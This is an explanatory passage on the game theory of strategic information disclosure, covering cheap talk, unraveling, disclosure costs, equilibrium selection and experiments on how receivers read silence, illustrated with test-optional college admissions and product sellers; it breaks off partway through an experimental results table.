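# Strategic Information Disclosure: When Self-Interested Revelation or Concealment Serves Society

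## What strategic disclosure is and how its results are judged

Strategic information disclosure is the choice of what to reveal and what to withhold, made by someone who has information that others need and a stake in how they use it. For example, sellers decide which test results to advertise, firms decide what to tell investors, and buyers decide whether to let a shop see how much they would be willing to pay. Economists study these choices with game theory, specifying what each party knows, wants and can say, then working out how people behave when they expect others to reason the same way. The theory took its present shape in the early 1980s, and economists use it to predict how much information people will reveal and to judge whether those concerned are better off as a result.

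College admissions in the United States are a well-documented case of strategic disclosure. Until 2020 most colleges required a standardized test score. When Covid-19 reduced the number of test sittings, most of them made the score optional, so applicants who had taken the SAT, the leading admissions test, could choose whether to send their results. *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores* (McManus, Howell and Hurwitz, 2023) uses data on 275,920 applicants to 50 selective colleges, including the scores they withheld. Only 44% of the applications included a score. Applicants generally sent high scores and withheld low ones, but of two people with the same score, the one with weaker grades was more likely to send it. Some applicants also sent a score to a college where it ranked high and withheld it from one where it ranked low. In the bottom quarter of the applicant pool, 56% of the colleges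 admitted withholders at a rate at least three percentage points higher than disclosers, while in the top quarter, 58% of the colleges favoured disclosers by that margin. These rates are not adjusted for grades or other factors, so they suggest how much was at stake but do not show the effect of sending a score.

### Sender, receiver, belief and equilibrium

The applicant in this story is the sender, who holds private information and chooses what to reveal. The college is the receiver, which sees what the applicant reveals, updates its beliefs and acts, here by admitting or rejecting the applicant. The sender's private information is called the type. Here it is the SAT score, and in other cases it is a product's quality or a buyer's willingness to pay. A message is whatever reaches the receiver, including a blank space.

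The receiver updates by Bayes' rule. After message m, the probability of type t is

Pr(t | m) = Pr(m | t) × Pr(t) / Pr(m),

so a type gains weight if it was common to begin with and if it often sends that message. Suppose that scores of 1000, 1200 and 1400 are equally common among applicants with a certain set of grades. A college that knows nothing about who sends scores will expect 1200 behind a blank. If it knows that only the 1400s send theirs, a blank leaves 1000 and 1200 as equally likely, and the expected score falls to 1100. If half of the 1200s send theirs as well, two blanks in three come from a 1000 and the expectation drops to about 1067. Economists call this expected value the posterior mean.

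In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a course at MIT, gives the usual definition, which has three conditions. Each type sends the message that serves it best, given how the receiver will react; the receiver's action is best, given its beliefs; and those beliefs follow from Bayes' rule after every message that some type sends. It is not an equilibrium for only the 1400s to send their scores, because the college would treat a 1200 who leaves a blank as an 1100, so that applicant would rather send the score. This is the first step in the chain of inference known as unraveling.

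More than half of the applications still arrived without a score, and one explanation is that most colleges had promised not to penalise a blank. *Test-Optional Admissions* (Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, 2023) models a college that can bind itself to such a promise. The college announces in advance which score it will impute to a blank, and applicants send their scores only if they are higher than that. If the college imputes 1200 in the example above, applicants who scored 1000 can safely withhold their scores, even though the college knows that blanks come from weaker applicants. It is less clear whether real applicants trusted the promise. McManus and colleagues found that applicants responded to the wording of each college's policy. But they also found that low scorers were less likely to send a score where Covid-19 had cut testing most, as one would expect if they hoped to pass for applicants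 who had never taken the test.

### Four communication regimes

What a sender can achieve depends on what the rules allow, and most models belong to one of four regimes.

*Cheap talk* consists of messages that take no money or effort to send and that nobody can check, such as an applicant's claim of a lifelong love of chemistry. Every type of sender can make the same statements, true or false, so the receiver's only basis for believing a statement is their own estimate of who would want to make it.

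In another regime the sender can still lie, but *larger lies take more risk or effort*. An applicant who inflates a record of volunteer work is more likely to be caught the more she exaggerates, and a manager who overstates profits must spend time and money on the accounts. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) shows that nearly every type exaggerates here, yet the receiver is not fooled on average. If colleges expect everyone to add twenty hours, an applicant who worked a hundred hours and writes "100" will pass for someone who worked eighty. So that applicant exaggerates too, taking on the risk without gaining an advantage over the others. Low types reveal themselves because each inflates by a predictable amount, while high types cluster at the top of the scale, where they cannot claim more.

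*Verifiable information*, also called hard evidence, is information that the sender can withhold but cannot falsify. An SAT score is close to this because the testing agency can confirm it. An applicant who scored 1000 can stay silent but cannot show a 1400. Results depend heavily on whether the sender can disclose only part of the evidence. Under simple evidence, the sender must either disclose everything or stay silent. Rich evidence also allows true but partial statements, such as reporting the mathematics result without the verbal one.

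In the remaining regime, the sender uses a *signalling scheme fixed in advance*. Before learning the facts, the sender adopts a rule that maps each type to a message, possibly at random, and must then follow it. A high school does something similar when it decides, before any examination, that transcripts will show only whether a student finished in the top half. It can choose which students to group together, but once the results are in, it cannot make an exception for a student who just missed the cutoff. Models with this kind of commitment are called Bayesian persuasion models.

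Kartik's model connects some of these regimes. It reduces to cheap talk when lying costs are zero, and the sender comes close to telling the truth as those costs grow without limit. If the sender can also stay silent, the limit is verifiable disclosure. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) instead varies verifiability and commitment separately. In its laboratory game, the sender announces a scheme and, with a known probability, can privately revise the message after seeing the facts. Theory predicts that firmer commitment makes messages more informative when they are unverifiable and less informative when they are verifiable. Informativeness changed in both predicted directions, but by less than the theory implies. Whether commitment helps the receiver therefore depends on whether the sender can lie.

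### How much survives in cheap talk

It might seem that unverifiable statements from an interested party carry no information at all. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that some of it can survive, in coarse form. In their equilibria the sender reveals only which of several intervals the type lies in, and the closer the two parties' interests, the more informative the talk can be. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found errors in the original proof and supplied a correct one; the theorem stands.)

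Suppose a teacher advises a college on how advanced a student's course should be. The student's readiness, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the teacher knows it. The college wants the course level to equal θ, while the teacher wants it slightly higher, at θ + b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual level and the one it wants.

Suppose b is 0.1, so the teacher wants each student placed 0.1 above their true level. If the college believed exact numbers, the teacher of a student at 0.4 would write 0.5. The college would learn to subtract 0.1, the teacher would add more, and the numbers would stop being informative. The teacher can still convey some information by writing "ready" for students above 0.3 and "not ready" for those below. The college then places each group at its average, 0.65 or 0.15. A teacher whose student is at exactly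 0.3 wants a placement of 0.4, which is equally far from both averages, so the teacher has no preference between the words. Teachers with weaker students prefer "not ready", and those with stronger students prefer "ready". Teachers don't exaggerate because calling a weaker student "ready" would raise the placement by 0.5, and they want it only 0.1 above the student's true level.

Wolitzky applies the same condition at every boundary to derive the general rule for this example, that each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. When b is 0.1, a third interval does not fit, because the second would have to be 0.4 longer than the first, and the third 0.8 longer than the first. If the bias is halved to 0.05, three words fit, with boundaries near 0.13 and 0.47. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the message conveys no information. The college's average squared error is 0.083 if it learns nothing,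 0.031 with two words and 0.016 with three. The top interval is always the longest, so praise is vaguer than criticism in this setting.

A "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores everything the sender says, always exists alongside the informative ones, so the theory gives the most that talk can convey but doesn't guarantee that it will convey that much. The coarseness of the reports also depends on the sender's ability to shade them by a small amount. If readiness came only in steps of a quarter, a teacher with a bias of 0.1 would report truthfully, because the next step up would overshoot the level the teacher wants the receiver to believe. A conflict of interest on one question can also leave room for honesty on another. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who only wants to make a sale. The buyer learns nothing from being told "these are good", but the seller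 has no reason to lie about which one is better. In the numerical case, saying which is better raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds and leaves the buyer better off.

### Whether the amount revealed is good

None of this settles whether more information would be an improvement. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, a review of disclosure by sellers, Milgrom (2008) asks when sellers report everything relevant and, separately, how prices and welfare respond. People often treat these as one question because they assume that revealing more facts must be better. Testing that assumption requires a measure of "better".

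Receiver welfare is the expected payoff of the receiver, the person who makes the decision. Total surplus is the sum of all parties' payoffs minus the costs of disclosure, such as testing and certification fees. The first best is the highest value of the chosen measure that the parties could reach if nobody behaved strategically.

Disclosure can change what sellers earn without changing the total surplus. In a set-up based on Georgiadis's *Module 13*, from a course on information economics, a seller knows the quality of a product, two buyers do not, and the buyers bid against each other until the price equals the quality they expect. Suppose the product is equally likely to be worth 100 or 40 to a buyer, and is worth nothing to the seller. Buyers who don't learn the quality pay 70, and buyers who do pay 100 or 40. Either way, a buyer gets the product and the trade creates 70 on average. When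 buyers learn the quality, the seller of a good product gains 30 and the seller of a bad one loses 30. If the seller of a good product has to pay 5 for a certificate, total surplus falls by 2.50 on average and nobody makes a better decision.

If the only change is that the product is now worth 60 to a seller who keeps it, uninformed buyers still pay 70 and both types of seller accept. Selling the good product creates 40, but selling the bad one destroys 20, for an average gain of 10. When buyers know the quality, the bad product stays with its owner and the average gain is 20, which is the first best. The information prevents a wasteful trade and would be worth having even after the cost of the certificate. Yet receiver welfare is zero in all these cases, because buyers compete until the seller gets the whole gain. Judging the results by buyers' welfare alone would therefore lead to the conclusion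 that quality information never matters.

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, presented the redistributive case in its purest form. He imagined an outsider who could tell every member of a community at once which future state of the world would come about, and asked how much they should jointly pay. His answer, quoted in Still Titled's *social value of homo economicus* (2009), was nothing. The blog objects that this contradicts common sense, and for most news it does. Hirshleifer's answer depends on his assumption that people could trade claims on a fixed stock of goods but could not change what they produced. A farmer who hears about a drought early enough can change production by planting another crop.

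Disclosing test scores can both shift benefits between applicants and create new ones. If a college has a fixed number of places, a score that lifts one applicant over another mostly moves a benefit between them, unless it also identifies who would gain more from the place. But colleges also use scores after admission. McManus and colleagues found that enrolled students who had withheld their scores earned lower grades and fewer credits in their first year, so colleges lacked scores for the students most likely to need academic support.

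### Before or after people know their type

A welfare judgement also depends on when it is made. For the teacher with a bias of 0.1, the average loss over all possible students is 0.093 if the college ignores all advice and 0.041 if the two words carry meaning. Before the teacher meets the student, both teacher and college prefer communication, which agrees with Crawford and Sobel's general finding. But if the student turns out to stand at 0.4, the teacher wants a level of 0.5, exactly what an uninformed college would choose. When the two words carry meaning, the college chooses 0.65 instead, so this teacher would prefer that it ignored all advice.

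In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) gives a bargaining example with the same feature. An object is worth $0 or $80 to its owner and $100 or $20 to a possible buyer, with equal probability, and each side knows only its own value. A mediator asks both for their values and recommends whether to trade and at what price. An owner at $0 and a buyer at $100 are eager to trade, but each is tempted to pose as the reluctant type (an owner at $80 or a buyer at $20) to get a better price. To remove that temptation, the mediator must sometimes let a worthwhile trade fail. The plan with the fewest failures gives each side an expected profit of $16.67 before anyone knows their value, but reluctant types get nothing from it. Another plan gives reluctant types $5 and eager types $25, an average of $15. A trader who does not yet know their type would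 choose the first plan, while an owner who already values the object at $80 would choose the second.

The two sides together expect $33.33 under the better plan, while the first best, with every worthwhile trade completed, would be $35. No rule can recover the difference, because each trader's value is private and neither has to trade at a loss. A shortfall from the first best therefore does not prove that a better rule exists. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, distinguish six meanings of "efficient", based on the stage at which welfare is evaluated and whether such incentive limits are taken into account. They also give an example of a rule that is efficient given those limits, but that everyone involved might still vote to replace.

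Test-optional admissions similarly help some people and hurt others. In the model of Dessein and colleagues, the college worries about public disapproval of its decisions, and hiding scores reduces that disapproval. A college that is free to choose how it treats missing scores never loses by making scores optional. The policy helps applicants whom the college favours more than the public does, such as fencers in one example, and hurts those whom it favours less, such as applicants from New Jersey in another. The public never gains, whichever group is applying, and sometimes loses. Applicants who did not yet know which group they would belong to would have to weigh the chance of gaining against the chance of losing.

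## Why silence can force everyone to reveal, and when it does not

In the admissions example, the applicant who scored 1200 had a reason to send the score once the college treated a blank as an 1100. If the receiver keeps applying this reasoning, nobody gains by hiding. Suppose a seller, the sender here, knows whether a product is worth 10, 20, 30 or 40 to buyers. The buyers think the four values are equally likely, and competition again makes them pay the value they expect. The seller can prove the value at no cost or stay silent.

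If every seller stayed silent, the price would be 25. The seller of a 40 would earn more by proving it, and buyers know this, so they rule out 40 when they see no proof. The average of the other three values is 20, so the seller of a 30 also discloses. Silence now means 10 or 20, which is worth 15 on average, so the seller of a 20 discloses too. Only the seller of a 10 is left, and that seller gets 10 with or without proof. Buyers can work through these steps before any sale, so the market need not pass through the intermediate prices.

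The result doesn't depend on the four values being equally common. Suppose that 97 products in 100 are worth 40, and one each is worth 30, 20 and 10. If nobody disclosed, the price would be 39.40. Sellers with products worth 40 would gain only 0.60 by proving it, but even a gain of 0.60 is reason to disclose. Once they do, sellers of the products worth 30 and then 20 disclose as before. Buyers end up offering 10 for an unproven product, even though nearly all products are worth 40.

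Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a monopolist could mislead customers who buy from it only once. He imagined boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may print the exact number, print a true but vague statement such as "at least six", or print nothing. Buyers conclude that an unlabelled box is empty and that "at least six" means exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have written "at least seven". Unraveling therefore works with rich as well as simple evidence, and buyers need no experience of the seller, only an understanding of what the seller wants. Under these assumptions, a law compelling disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying.

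Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold data but not misreport it. His proof uses averages instead of steps. In terms of prices, no seller accepts less than the product's true value, because a seller who proves that value receives it. Prices also equal true values on average, because buyers' expectations are correct on average, so no seller can receive more than the true value either. Many exceptions to unraveling arise because some seller has to accept less than the true value, which allows another to receive more.

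### The premises

The argument rests on six premises:

- The seller cannot fake evidence. If the seller of a 10 could produce a proof of 40, the proof would be cheap talk.
- Disclosure is free. When 97 products in 100 were worth 40, their sellers disclosed for a gain of 0.60, so a fee of 1 could have stopped the chain at its first step.
- Buyers know that the seller has the information. Otherwise a seller with bad news can pass for one who has no news.
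- Every seller wants to look better, and everyone agrees on what "better" means. By contrast, a buyer who deals with a price-setting seller may lose by revealing a high willingness to pay.
- Precise proof is possible, so a seller can distinguish the product from every worse one.
- Buyers are sceptical, and they expect the worst of anything the seller leaves out.

Milgrom calls the last of these "extreme skepticism". His model also has an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every report, so the salesman reports nothing useful. He excludes it by requiring the buyer to respond sensibly to any report, even an unexpected one. A buyer who sees proof of a 40 has no good reason to ignore it. If buyers instead inferred nothing from silence and paid 25, the sellers of the 10s and 20s would stay silent. Experiments are needed to find out how sceptical people really are.

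A seller who can't prove quality can sometimes guarantee it instead. Grossman considers cases where quality is too hard to verify but a breakdown is easy to observe. Suppose a car is worth 1,000 if it runs and 400 if it breaks down. A full warranty pays 600 after a breakdown, so a buyer who has one can pay 1,000 without knowing how reliable the car is. The seller of a car with a 10% chance of breaking down expects to keep 940, and the seller of one with a 50% chance expects to keep 700. If someone offers a car for 820 without a warranty, buyers infer that it is the unreliable one, because the seller of the reliable car would make 120 less than by selling with a warranty. The unreliable car is worth at most 700 to them, so they refuse. Both sellers therefore offer the full warranty. Buyers never learn which car is which, but neither seller profits from their ignorance. The argument assumes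 that buyers dislike risk and that how they drive does not affect the chance of a breakdown.

### Senders who do not all want the same thing

Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990), in *Strategic Information Revelation*, extended the question from sales to any game in which the players can first make certifiable statements about what they know, and gave sufficient conditions for complete revelation. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, describe those conditions as requiring that types can be ranked so that everyone would prefer to pass for a higher type, and that each type has evidence ruling out all the lower ones. One example is a market where firms with privately known costs sell the same product and choose how much to produce. A firm earns more if its rivals believe its costs are low, because they then produce less. Rivals therefore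 treat silence as a sign of the highest possible cost, and every firm with a lower cost reveals it.

Hagenbach and colleagues replace the ranking with a more general set of arrows between types. An arrow runs from one type to another if the first would gain from everyone mistaking it for the second. A "worst-case type" in a group is one that no other member of the group would want to imitate. Receivers can deter concealment by attributing any vague message to a worst-case type among those who could have sent it. This supports full revelation if two conditions hold. Every possible message, including silence, must have a worst-case type among its possible senders. Each type must also have a message of its own for which it is the worst-case type. The two conditions are also necessary if receivers always attribute an unexpected message to a single type. The first condition always holds when the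 arrows form no loops.

The more general condition also covers the teacher from the cheap-talk example. That teacher wanted placements only slightly above the truth, so not every type wants to look as high as possible. But the arrows still point only upwards, because no teacher wants a student to look weaker. If the teacher could show the college a reliable test result, the college could treat silence as a readiness of 0, and every teacher would prefer to show the result. Hard evidence therefore allows complete revelation under the same conflict of interest that limited cheap talk to two words.

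Full revelation can fail when the arrows from each type of sender to the types it wants to be mistaken for form a loop. In an example adapted from Hagenbach and colleagues, an adviser privately favours one of two policies, A or B, and has evidence about which is better for a minister, who knows neither the preference nor the evidence. If the minister takes silence to mean evidence for one policy, an adviser who favours that policy but has evidence for the other will stay silent. Responding to silence with a coin toss does not help, because such an adviser prefers an even chance of getting the favoured policy to revealing evidence that would rule it out. The minister can still learn everything if there is a third option, such as doing nothing, that the minister prefers to a coin toss and that every adviser likes even less than the policy they oppose.

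A similar problem arises when buyers disagree about which product is better. de Meza (1984), in *Private disclosure*, found that a truthful monopolist with free disclosure never withholds socially valuable information from identical, rational buyers, but may reveal too little when buyers rank the products differently. Suppose a cider is equally likely to be sweet or dry. Half the buyers would pay 10 for sweet and 2 for dry, and the rest would pay 10 for dry and 2 for sweet. Without a label, everyone is willing to pay 6, and the seller earns 6 per head. With a label, the seller does best by charging 10 and selling to half the buyers, which brings in 5 per head. Sellers of sweet and dry cider have the same reason to leave the label off, so buyers can't infer from a missing label which kind they are getting.

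### Coarse proof and limited attention

A seller can often prove something, but not the exact truth. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) distinguishes cases where each type can prove exactly what it has found from cases where some types can always imitate others, such as when a certificate confirms only that a result has reached a certain threshold.

When buyers are sceptical of silence, sellers show every certificate they can get, but buyers still cannot distinguish between products with the same certificates. Suppose quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the only available certificate confirms that it is at least 0.5. All sellers above that line show the certificate and receive 0.75, their average quality, while the rest receive 0.25. A seller whose product has quality 0.9 receives less than it is worth but cannot prove it. A second certificate at 0.75 would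 raise that seller's price to 0.875 and lower the price of a product of quality 0.6 from 0.75 to 0.625.

The same thing can happen if precise evidence exists but the receiver has no time to study it. In a variant of his model, Milgrom supposes that the buyer can absorb only some of the data. A salesman with ten test results and a buyer who can take in three will report the best three. If these are 9, 8 and 8, the buyer correctly infers that none of the other seven is above 8, but cannot tell whether they are all 8s or all 2s.

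### When disclosure costs something

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Verrecchia (1983) showed how a cost can stop the chain of disclosure partway. The cost might be an auditor's fee or the profit a firm loses when competitors read its report. The threshold for disclosing depends only on what each seller stands to gain, and Jovanovic concluded that sellers disclose more than is good for society.

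Let quality again be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, let the price equal expected quality, and let disclosure cost c. If sellers above some threshold t disclose, the silent ones are spread evenly between 0 and t, so buyers pay t/2 for an undisclosed product. A seller exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

When disclosure costs 0.1, the bottom fifth of sellers stay silent. If nobody disclosed, the price would be 0.5, so sellers worth more than 0.6 would gain by disclosing. Once they disclose, the price for silent sellers falls to 0.3, and those worth more than 0.4 disclose too. The price then falls to 0.2, and those worth more than 0.3 follow. Each step adds fewer sellers, and the threshold settles at 0.2. Silent sellers then receive 0.1, and the best of them would gain nothing by paying 0.1 to raise the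 price by 0.1. When disclosure costs 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

Sellers between 0.1 and 0.2 accept less than their products are worth, because proving their quality would cost more than it would add to the price. Sellers below 0.1 receive more than theirs are worth as a result. When quality varies more widely, a smaller share of sellers stays silent. If quality ran from 0 to 2 and disclosure still cost 0.1, the threshold would still be 0.2, but only a tenth of sellers would fall below it.

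### When the sender may have nothing to disclose

Milgrom pointed out that his result requires that the buyer can check a claim such as "I have reported everything I know". Without that ability, a seller with bad news can pass for one with no news. Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) modeled this possibility by assuming that disclosure is free but a seller who knows nothing can't prove it.

Georgiadis works through the simplest version, with only two qualities. Using the values of 100 and 40 from the earlier example, suppose that half of all sellers know their product's quality. Out of every four sellers, one knows that the product is good and discloses this. The other three stay silent. Two of them don't know their product's quality, and their products are worth 70 on average. The third knows that the product is bad. Buyers pay the average value of the three silent sellers' products, 60,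 so the seller of the bad product gets 60 instead of 40 even though buyers are not making a mistake.

With quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, let p be the probability that the seller is informed. Informed sellers disclose if their quality is above t. The silent group then contains a share 1 − p of uninformed sellers, whose average quality is 1/2, and a share pt of informed sellers, whose average is t/2. Disclosure is free, so the price of silence must equal t:

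t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0,

and the positive solution simplifies to t = √(1 − p) / [1 + √(1 − p)]. The probability that a seller stays silent is simply √(1 − p).

| Chance that the seller is informed | Threshold t | Share of sellers who are silent | Share of silent sellers who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
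| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

A small doubt about what the seller knows has a large effect. If only one seller in a hundred is uninformed, one in ten stays silent, and nine out of ten of those silent sellers are hiding bad news. Uninformed sellers bear the loss. When p is 0.9, their products are worth 0.5 on average but sell for 0.24, while every informed seller who hides gets more than the product is worth. In this model, a wider range of quality does not make silence rarer, because if quality ran from 0 to 2, the threshold would double and the same share of sellers would stay silent.

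The two obstacles reinforce each other. With only a disclosure cost of 0.1, the threshold is 0.20. With only a 10% chance that the seller is uninformed, it is 0.24. With both, it is 0.35. Because a silent seller might be uninformed, buyers pay silent sellers more, so fewer sellers find it worth paying to disclose.

### Costs that only the sender knows

Both models assume that buyers know how large the obstacle to disclosure is. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, combine the two in a single model where buyers cannot observe each seller's disclosure cost. If every seller has the same cost, the model gives the threshold of Jovanovic and Verrecchia. If each seller's cost is either zero or infinite, it becomes the model of Dye and of Jung and Kwon, because a seller with no information to disclose faces, in effect, an infinite cost. In every case, the price buyers pay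 a silent seller equals the average quality of the sellers whose quality, minus their own disclosure cost, is below that price.

Suppose that half of all sellers can disclose for free and half would have to pay 0.4, with quality again spread evenly between 0 and 1. A silent seller then receives a price of about 0.28. Sellers with free disclosure reveal any quality above 0.28, while the others reveal only qualities above 0.68, so a seller with quality 0.3 may disclose while one with quality 0.65 stays silent. In total, 52% of sellers disclose, compared with 60% if everyone had to pay 0.2, which is the same cost on average. Fewer disclose when costs are uncertain because buyers can't tell whether a silent seller has low quality or a high disclosure cost. Bertomeu and colleagues show that this effect also holds for normally distributed costs, provided that the average cost is low enough or the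 costs vary enough.

Random costs also help explain why firms volunteer bad news, which the simple threshold models rule out. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to 19,060 yearly observations of firms that could choose whether to forecast their earnings. They measured news as the gap between actual earnings and what analysts had expected. They estimate that a firm whose earnings match expectations has a 34% chance of issuing a forecast, compared with 38% if earnings are one standard deviation better and 30% if they are one standard deviation worse. Good news therefore makes disclosure only slightly more likely. To fit this pattern, disclosure costs have to vary so much that about a third of firms have a negative cost, meaning that they would rather disclose even if it did not affect their share price. One reason could be fear of a lawsuit over withheld news.

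However, the researchers infer these costs from the disclosure decisions that the costs are supposed to explain, rather than from measured expenses, so anything else that affects those decisions counts as a cost. The estimates also assume that a firm's cost is unrelated to its news. When Bertomeu and colleagues relax that assumption, the data no longer determine the size of the average cost.

Their theory also shows that full disclosure is possible even when disclosure has a positive cost, contrary to common belief. If the worst possible quality is worth zero, an equilibrium in which everyone discloses exists if and only if no seller's cost exceeds the value of the product. A fixed fee of 0.1 rules out this equilibrium because some products are worth less than 0.1. With a fee of 10% of the product's value, everyone discloses, because even the seller of a poor product keeps 90% of its value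 and would get nothing by staying silent.

A fixed fee can also leave full disclosure intact if very bad outcomes are common enough. The earlier chain stopped because the gap between the best and the average silent seller, t/2, shrank as the threshold fell, until it was no larger than the fee. Bertomeu and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a Laplace distribution, which has no lower limit and gives more weight to extreme values than the bell curve does. In the lower half of this distribution, the average quality below any point is exactly 1 less than the quality at that point. If the fee is 0.5, the chain never stops, because however bad the product, the best silent seller gains 1 before the fee by disclosing.

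Bertomeu and colleagues also describe a stranger route to full revelation, in which sellers who can't afford proof publicly waste money. With a fee of 0.1, the seller of something worth 0.05 could spend 0.05 on a worthless audit. Buyers would take the spending as a sign of quality and pay 0.05, leaving the seller with nothing. This is an equilibrium because no seller could do better by spending a different amount. But all sellers below 0.2 do worse than in the ordinary equilibrium, where they receive 0.1 without spending anything, so it is doubtful that a market would settle on it.

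### Several equilibria and how to choose between them

Disclosure costs can produce more than one equilibrium because a seller's decision to stay silent depends on who else is silent. In the market where 97 products in 100 are worth 40 and the other three are worth 30, 20 and 10, disclosure might cost 1. If everyone is silent, the price is 39.40. The seller of a product worth 40 would keep only 39 after paying for proof, so nobody discloses. But if buyers believe that only the seller of the product worth 10 would stay silent, they pay 10 for any undisclosed product, and every other seller discloses. Both outcomes are equilibria, and buyers' beliefs are correct in each.

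There is a third equilibrium in which 40 of the 97 sellers of the best product, worth 40, disclose. The other 57 and the three sellers of worse products stay silent, and their products are worth 39 on average, so the sellers of the best product are indifferent to disclosing. Oddly, a higher fee increases disclosure in this equilibrium. If the fee rises to 2, the silent group's average must fall to 38 to keep these sellers indifferent, so 70 of them must disclose instead of 40. Bertomeu and colleagues find the same pattern in a market with a fixed disclosure cost of 3 and two overlapping groups of firms, one weaker and one stronger. Silent firms can be priced at about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8, depending on how many of the stronger firms stay silent, and a higher cost leads to more disclosure in the middle equilibrium.

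To choose between equilibria, Bertomeu and colleagues use neologism-proofness, a test Farrell devised for cheap talk in 1993. An equilibrium fails the test if some group of senders could make an unexpected announcement that would benefit all of them and no other sender, provided the receiver correctly understood who was making it. When buyers pay 10 for silence, all sellers could announce, "We are all staying silent, so treat us as average." Each would then receive 39.40, more than before, and buyers would be right to believe them. This equilibrium therefore fails, and the middle one fails for the same reason. In their model, only the equilibrium with the highest price of silence and the least disclosure can pass. Full disclosure survives only when there is no equilibrium with partial disclosure. Under this test, higher costs can no longer increase disclosure.

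*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) applies a broader version of the test, in which a group of types can coordinate on several messages, including ones already in use. Its model has no disclosure costs, so it can't settle the case with the fee, but it shows that costless disclosure can also have more than one equilibrium. In one example, an incumbent knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would be better for voters, and both are equally likely. Voters get 1 from the better challenger, 0 from the other and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. They elect the better challenger if the incumbent reveals which one it is, but keep the incumbent if they hear nothing and still think the odds are even. Voters can still force the incumbent to reveal the answer by treating silence as strong evidence for, say, the left-wing challenger, because the incumbent then loses either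 way. But the incumbent has the same reason to hide either answer, so voters have no grounds for interpreting silence that way, and only the equilibrium with silence is coalition-proof.

The test can also favour some disclosure. In another example, a product has high or low quality and a second feature that the seller would rather keep private. If all sellers stay silent, each gets a payoff of about 0.71. Sellers of high-quality products can get 1 by proving the quality without mentioning the other feature, so they break away. The coalition-proof outcome reveals the quality and hides the feature.

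Both tests assume that receivers will accept an unexpected announcement if it makes sense for exactly the senders who would benefit. The other equilibria could persist if receivers distrust such announcements as much as they distrust silence. Gieczewski and Titova note that most earlier work instead selects the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, which in the incumbent example means full revelation. In some games, no equilibrium passes their own test.

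## Whether audiences draw the right conclusion from silence

To test whether people are as sceptical as unraveling requires, experimenters need to compare a receiver's estimate after silence with the average type of the senders who actually stay silent. A receiver is sceptical enough if the two are equal. Assuming the worst is too sceptical if some senders with middling news also stay silent. For example, if silent sellers' products are worth 10 and 20 equally often, the right estimate is 15. A buyer who estimates 25 is not sceptical enough, and one who estimates 10 is too sceptical.

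Scepticism about silence is different from distrust of what a sender says. A buyer who sees proof of a 30 and still estimates 25, for example, is distrusting a message that cannot be false. People can err in opposite directions on the two. Receivers in disclosure experiments usually think too well of silent senders, but Fréchette and colleagues found receivers too suspicious of unverifiable messages when the sender was largely bound to an announced scheme.

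A naive receiver ignores the sender's motives. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) defines a naive belief as the one a receiver would hold if they thought the sender had disclosed the result of every experiment the sender ran. Such a receiver takes silence to mean that there was nothing to report, and so keeps their initial estimate.

### What naive buyers cost, and whom

In the example of four equally common products worth 10, 20, 30 and 40, with free proof, each seller now faces one group of competing buyers and cannot tell whether the group is naive or sceptical. Naive groups pay 25 for an unproven product, and sceptical groups pay the true average value of the silent sellers' products. Four groups in five are naive.

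If only the seller of the 10 stayed silent, sceptical buyers would pay 10, and silence would bring in 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 10 = 22 on average. That is more than 20, so the seller of the 20 stays silent too. Sceptical buyers then pay 15 and silence brings in 23 on average, so the seller of the 30 still discloses. The chain of disclosure stops halfway, even though every seller has proof and can show it for free.

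The seller of the product worth 10 gains 13 from this, and the seller of the product worth 20 gains 3. Naive buyers fund all of these gains by paying 25 for products worth 15 on average, while sceptical buyers break even. If the products are worth nothing to the sellers, total surplus does not change. But if an owner would get 12 from keeping any of the products, each sale of the product worth 10 reduces total surplus by 2.

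If only two in five groups of buyers are naive, the seller of the product worth 20 would get at most 19 by staying silent, and so discloses. The seller of the product worth 10 still stays silent, and naive buyers pay 25 for it. Because sceptical buyers lead sellers of better products to disclose, naive buyers encounter silent sellers less often but lose more on average when they do.

### The number game

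Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021) used a simple sender-receiver game to test whether people infer bad news from silence. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence.

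Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, built on that design with 173 participants at the University of Nottingham. The sender sees a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either shows it or sends a blank. The receiver then guesses the number. A receiver whose guess is off by d earns 110 − 20d^1.4 points, while the sender earns 110 − 20(5 − guess)^1.4 and so always wants a higher guess. Participants played 30 rounds without learning the numbers behind the blanks. Each receiver faced one sender in one treatment and two rival senders in the other.

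| | One sender | Two rival senders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 1s disclosed | 7% | 9% |
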